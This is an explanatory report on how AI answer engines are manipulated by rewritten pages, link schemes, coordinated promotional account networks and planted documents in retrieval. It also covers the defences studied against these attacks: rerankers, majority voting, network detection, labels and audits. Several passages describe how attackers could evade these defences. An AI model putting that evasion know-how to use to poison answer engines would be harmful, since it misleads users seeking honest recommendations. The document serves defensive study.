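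### Rewritten pages that remain accurate

Persuasive arguments are easier to recognise than a page reworded to suit an AI answer engine without changing its facts. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a defence for this case called GEO Defender. They consider optimisation and manipulation different in intent but not in method, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the text alone.

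The first part of the system is a reranker trained on three pages at a time: an original page, a rewritten version of it, and another relevant page. The reranker learns to place both untouched pages above the rewritten one. For each page $d$ and query $q$, the researchers measure how far training has changed the ranking by

$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d\mid q)}$$

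where $\pi$ is the page's share of the total when the reranker's scores for all the candidates are converted into shares that add up to 1. If a page's share falls from 40% to 10%, for example, $r$ is about −1.39. Training lowers $r$ for rewritten pages relative to untouched ones. It also keeps $r$ similar for the two untouched pages, so that their order depends on relevance as before.

The second part is a set of rules that the answering model receives with the pages. A language model drafted the rules by comparing answers that avoided rewritten pages with answers that used rewritten pages or rejected good ones. Some rules describe warning signs, and others protect legitimate pages that share those signs. Under these rules, the answering model can use a page normally, keep it only as a fallback, or ignore it.

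Li and colleagues tested the system on 616 cases, each with nine untouched pages and one rewritten page. The reranker passed five of the ten to the answering model. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. With a perplexity filter, the share was 50.0%. The system learned from only 36 examples produced by three rewriting methods, but it protected substantially against four methods that were not in those examples.

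The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributes. The last column compares how much the answers used the untouched pages with how much an undefended system used them when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of untouched pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| A fixed warning to the model | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
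| Rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Reranker and rules | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The warning made the model use fewer sources of every kind. The reranker alone provided most of the protection and increased the use of untouched pages. Adding the rules halved the remaining attacks but reduced good evidence by 12 percentage points, so a company might reasonably leave the rules out.

The test treats every rewritten page as an attack, so it does not show that GEO Defender can separate manipulation from honest optimisation. A charity that used the same software to make an accurate page clearer would probably lose its place too. The penalty also seems to more than cancel the advantage of rewriting. If answers cited only two of the five pages the model received, an average page among the ten would appear in 20% of answers, about three times as often as the rewritten pages did under the defence.

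The attackers in this test never saw the new rankings. On a live engine, they could publish several versions and keep the one that ranked best. The *RLRF* experiments showed that authors can train a writing model on rankings alone, so the company would probably have to retrain its reranker regularly.

### Links from sites that sell them

Anti-TrustRank reverses TrustRank. It starts from known bad sites and follows links backwards, giving a site a worse score for linking to them. This works well against link farms, whose members link heavily to each other. Because the penalty depends on a site's own outgoing links, a competitor cannot trigger it, as they could if the engine penalised incoming links.

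Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, tested whether such methods could reduce visits to unreliable news sites. They used 3,211 news sites with existing reliability ratings and looked for other sites that linked disproportionately to the unreliable ones. This was how they identified "link schemes", sites that place huge numbers of links with little context to raise other sites' traffic. They then simulated changes to the links and used a statistical model to predict each news site's search traffic.

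Their best method reduced predicted traffic to unreliable sites by 35% and to reliable ones by 11%. On a much larger map of 93.9 million sites, removing the link schemes lowered PageRank by 10% for unreliable sites and 2% for reliable ones. The effect was smaller on the larger map but more selective. Reliable sites were affected too because the schemes also link to them, sometimes perhaps without their owners' knowledge.

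These are predictions, and nobody has tested the method in a live search engine. The unreliable sites with political ratings were overwhelmingly on the extreme right, so a company that used the reliability ratings directly would face accusations of political bias. Carragher and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that requires no judgement about news. Link sellers often serve customers in many unrelated fields, and searching for this pattern identified sellers more accurately but found fewer of them. A seller could respond by running a separate set of sites for each field, which would cost more.

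### Accounts that work together

Link analysis does little against someone who publishes on a platform that AI engines already use. *GEOHunter* describes such an operation on three Chinese platforms. The researchers ordered two articles about an invented company from a GEO firm, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They found 3,755. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers.

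The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it was recently active and promoted several clients, shared titles with another account for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In a hand-checked sample of Bilibili accounts, 92.3% of the accounts this rule accepted belonged to the network, and the rule found 92.3% of the network's accounts. The sample came from accounts whose titles named the network's clients, so many of them were likely to be members. The rule would probably produce a larger share of false alarms if it were applied to every account on a platform.

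These signs lasted longer than the style of the articles. In March 2026 a national television programme in China exposed the use of ranked lists to manipulate AI assistants. The share of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%. A detector trained to recognise ranked lists would have missed a growing share of the articles. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast.

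Google has studied a similar approach for video. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a system that first groups accounts apparently run by the same operator, using signals such as when they post and how they use Google's programming interfaces. A language model then checks whether the channels contain mass-produced synthetic material. The system acts only when it finds both kinds of evidence. It penalises clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers.

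Google set the thresholds for automatic punishment high to protect legitimate creators who use AI. For synthetic spoken stories, 95% of the content classifier's decisions to punish were correct, and it caught 83% of the violations. For sexual material, its decisions to punish were equally accurate, but it caught 68% of the violations. It was less reliable at clearing channels. In the shocking and gory category, 28% of its automatic approvals were wrong.

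Mathur and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned. The share of wrong decisions could be higher, since some owners may not have appealed. Their paper calls the system "designed for" video platforms, while the abstract by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) on Google's research site describes it as deployed on one. *The Synthetic Gap* (2026) describes a companion system in which several AI agents investigate suspicious groups of channels.

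Nothing in this research shows that Google uses the method on web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* suggests that it could, but that is the journalist's speculation. A video platform can see how its account holders log in and upload, whereas a search engine has much less information about who runs a site on someone else's server. So Reddit or Bilibili could apply the method to their own accounts more easily than Google could.

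An operator can avoid such detection by giving each account one client, varying the titles and spreading the posts over several weeks, but this takes more accounts and more work per client. The network in *GEOHunter* already replaces its accounts often. More than half of the accounts that began posting in 2025 had published nothing promotional in the last sixty days of the study, so removing an old account may do little to disrupt the operator.

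### Outvoting the planted documents

Some planted pages will pass every filter, so a search company can also try to limit their effect on the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of corrupted passages on a small, undefended Llama model. The model gave the false answer 0.4% of the time with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence in which the language model first answers the question separately from each retrieved document. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The language model writes the final answer using only the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them. If two sets are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked documents, which are harder for an attacker to replace.

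Suppose an engine retrieves ten documents about the year a bridge opened. Eight honest ones give the right year, and two planted ones give the same wrong year. If the system detects every contradiction, it keeps the largest consistent set, which is the eight honest documents, so the planted ones don't affect the answer. If six of the ten are planted, it keeps those six and discards the four honest ones, which leaves the language model with no evidence of the right year. With five of each, it keeps the group that contains the top-ranked document.

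Shen and colleagues prove that if the system detects contradictions perfectly, it keeps exactly the honest documents as long as fewer than half are planted. If detection is imperfect, their guarantee holds only when at most one fifth of the documents are planted. In that case, the chance of choosing a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows, but the theorem gives no exact probability for a list of ten.

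The guarantee also requires the detector to make few mistakes. With eight honest documents, it must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. These rates can't be compared directly with the 6.25% limit, because they include mistakes that would not matter here, but they leave little margin for error.

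The more serious difficulty is that recommendations rarely contradict each other the way dates do. A list of Mexican restaurants that includes the invented Sol Azteca does not contradict one that leaves it out. Shen and colleagues argue that a successful attack must change the answer, so the altered answer will differ from the honest ones. But it may not contradict them, so an attacker who adds a product without criticising the others may go unnoticed.

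Honest documents may also disagree, in which case an attacker doesn't need a majority. If seven honest reviewers split two, two, two and one over the best air purifier, three planted reviews that agree form the largest group among the ten.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates what most documents have in common by calculating the geometric median of their vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In one dimension, if eight documents lie at 0 and two at 10, the average is 2 but the median is 0. If six of the ten lie at 10, the median moves to 10, so this method also depends on an honest majority.

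Evidence from China suggests that this assumption often holds but can fail. Across nine AI engines, accounts in the *GEOHunter* network had written 4.5% of the pages cited in answers to shopping questions. The share rises to 20% if we count every page that named the client, though some of those pages were genuine. But in two of three runs of a question about road bikes, Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the network's claim that one client was the "king" of bicycle makers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the phrase in their titles. A system that trusted the majority might have accepted the claim.

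The researchers recommend that AI engines count pages from one coordinated group as a single piece of evidence. This would make voting more reliable, since 30 accounts run by the same firm would no longer outvote five independent reviewers. The engine has to identify the group first, so a group it fails to detect could still manipulate the answer.

Voting also takes extra computing. With ten documents, Shen and colleagues' method needs eleven calls to the language model instead of one, plus 45 comparisons by the smaller model. Engineers can generate the ten separate answers at the same time to limit the delay, but they still have to pay for them. For longer lists, the researchers compare random samples of documents, favouring the more reliable ones.

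### Penalties and appeals

Companies and governments can also make manipulation less profitable without changing the model. Google lets people report sites that break its rules and uses the reports to improve its detection. According to Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*, the company tries to notify owners when its staff act against their content, and owners can request another review after fixing the problem. Appeals reduce the harm from false alarms, although an honest shop may lose weeks of sales while it waits.

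Explaining why text was flagged also helps manipulators. SCI-Defense records which persuasive device caused a flag, which lets an innocent seller contest it but shows a manipulator which sentence to rewrite. Google says it learned this lesson from the publication of PageRank, so it limits what it reveals.

If Google punished every company praised in a fake comment, a company could get a competitor punished by posting fake praise of it. Instead, the platform hosting the comments can remove the accounts that post them, and regulators can pursue the firms that sell fake praise. In the bicycle campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, so acting against one firm could achieve more than removing its articles one by one.

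### Labels and audits

Wen, Zhang and colleagues argue for new rules in a position paper, *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026). They want AI answers to carry a label when a source the model used has a commercial connection to what it recommends. They also want users to see why an engine chose its sources and what other evidence it could have used.

One objection is that such labels would often be wrong and may make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues reply that engines should show a label only when the evidence is clear, such as an affiliate link or code that marks a link as sponsored. This would reduce false labels, but an honest reviewer who marks a paid link would get a label, while a company that posts a fake comment with no link would not. Labels might therefore give companies another reason to conceal payments unless regulators also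 punish concealment.

Chinese law already requires advertisements to be identifiable, but the network described in *GEOHunter* published hundreds of thousands of promotional articles. The rule gives regulators grounds to act, but they first have to connect the articles to the firm that sold them.

Other critics argue that citations already let users check an answer, or that better technical defences will make new rules unnecessary. Wen and colleagues reply that citations show only the pages the engine selected, not the ones it rejected, and that technical defences mainly target false or malicious text, while paid promotion can be accurate. This is a convincing case for disclosure, since even a perfect detector of false claims would not reveal who paid for a true one. The case for contestability is weaker, because few people looking for a moisturiser will study a list of rejected sources,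 though journalists and competitors might.

The paper's most practical proposal is for outsiders to audit AI engines by repeatedly asking the same questions and recording the answers and citations. It suggests daily checks for two weeks, then weekly ones, and estimates API fees at $50 to $300. Such an audit could have recorded the rise of self-ranking lists without relying on companies that sell GEO tools.

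Auditors would need to repeat each question many times to distinguish manipulation from ordinary variation. In a small test by Wen and colleagues, rewording changed which sites Google's Gemini models cited for each of the 30 questions. In *GEOHunter*, three runs of the same question on the same assistant either all named the client or all omitted it only 71% of the time. Auditors may also lack access to some assistants. *GEOHunter* was conducted from the United States and could not test Doubao, a widely used Chinese assistant that blocks visitors from outside mainland China.
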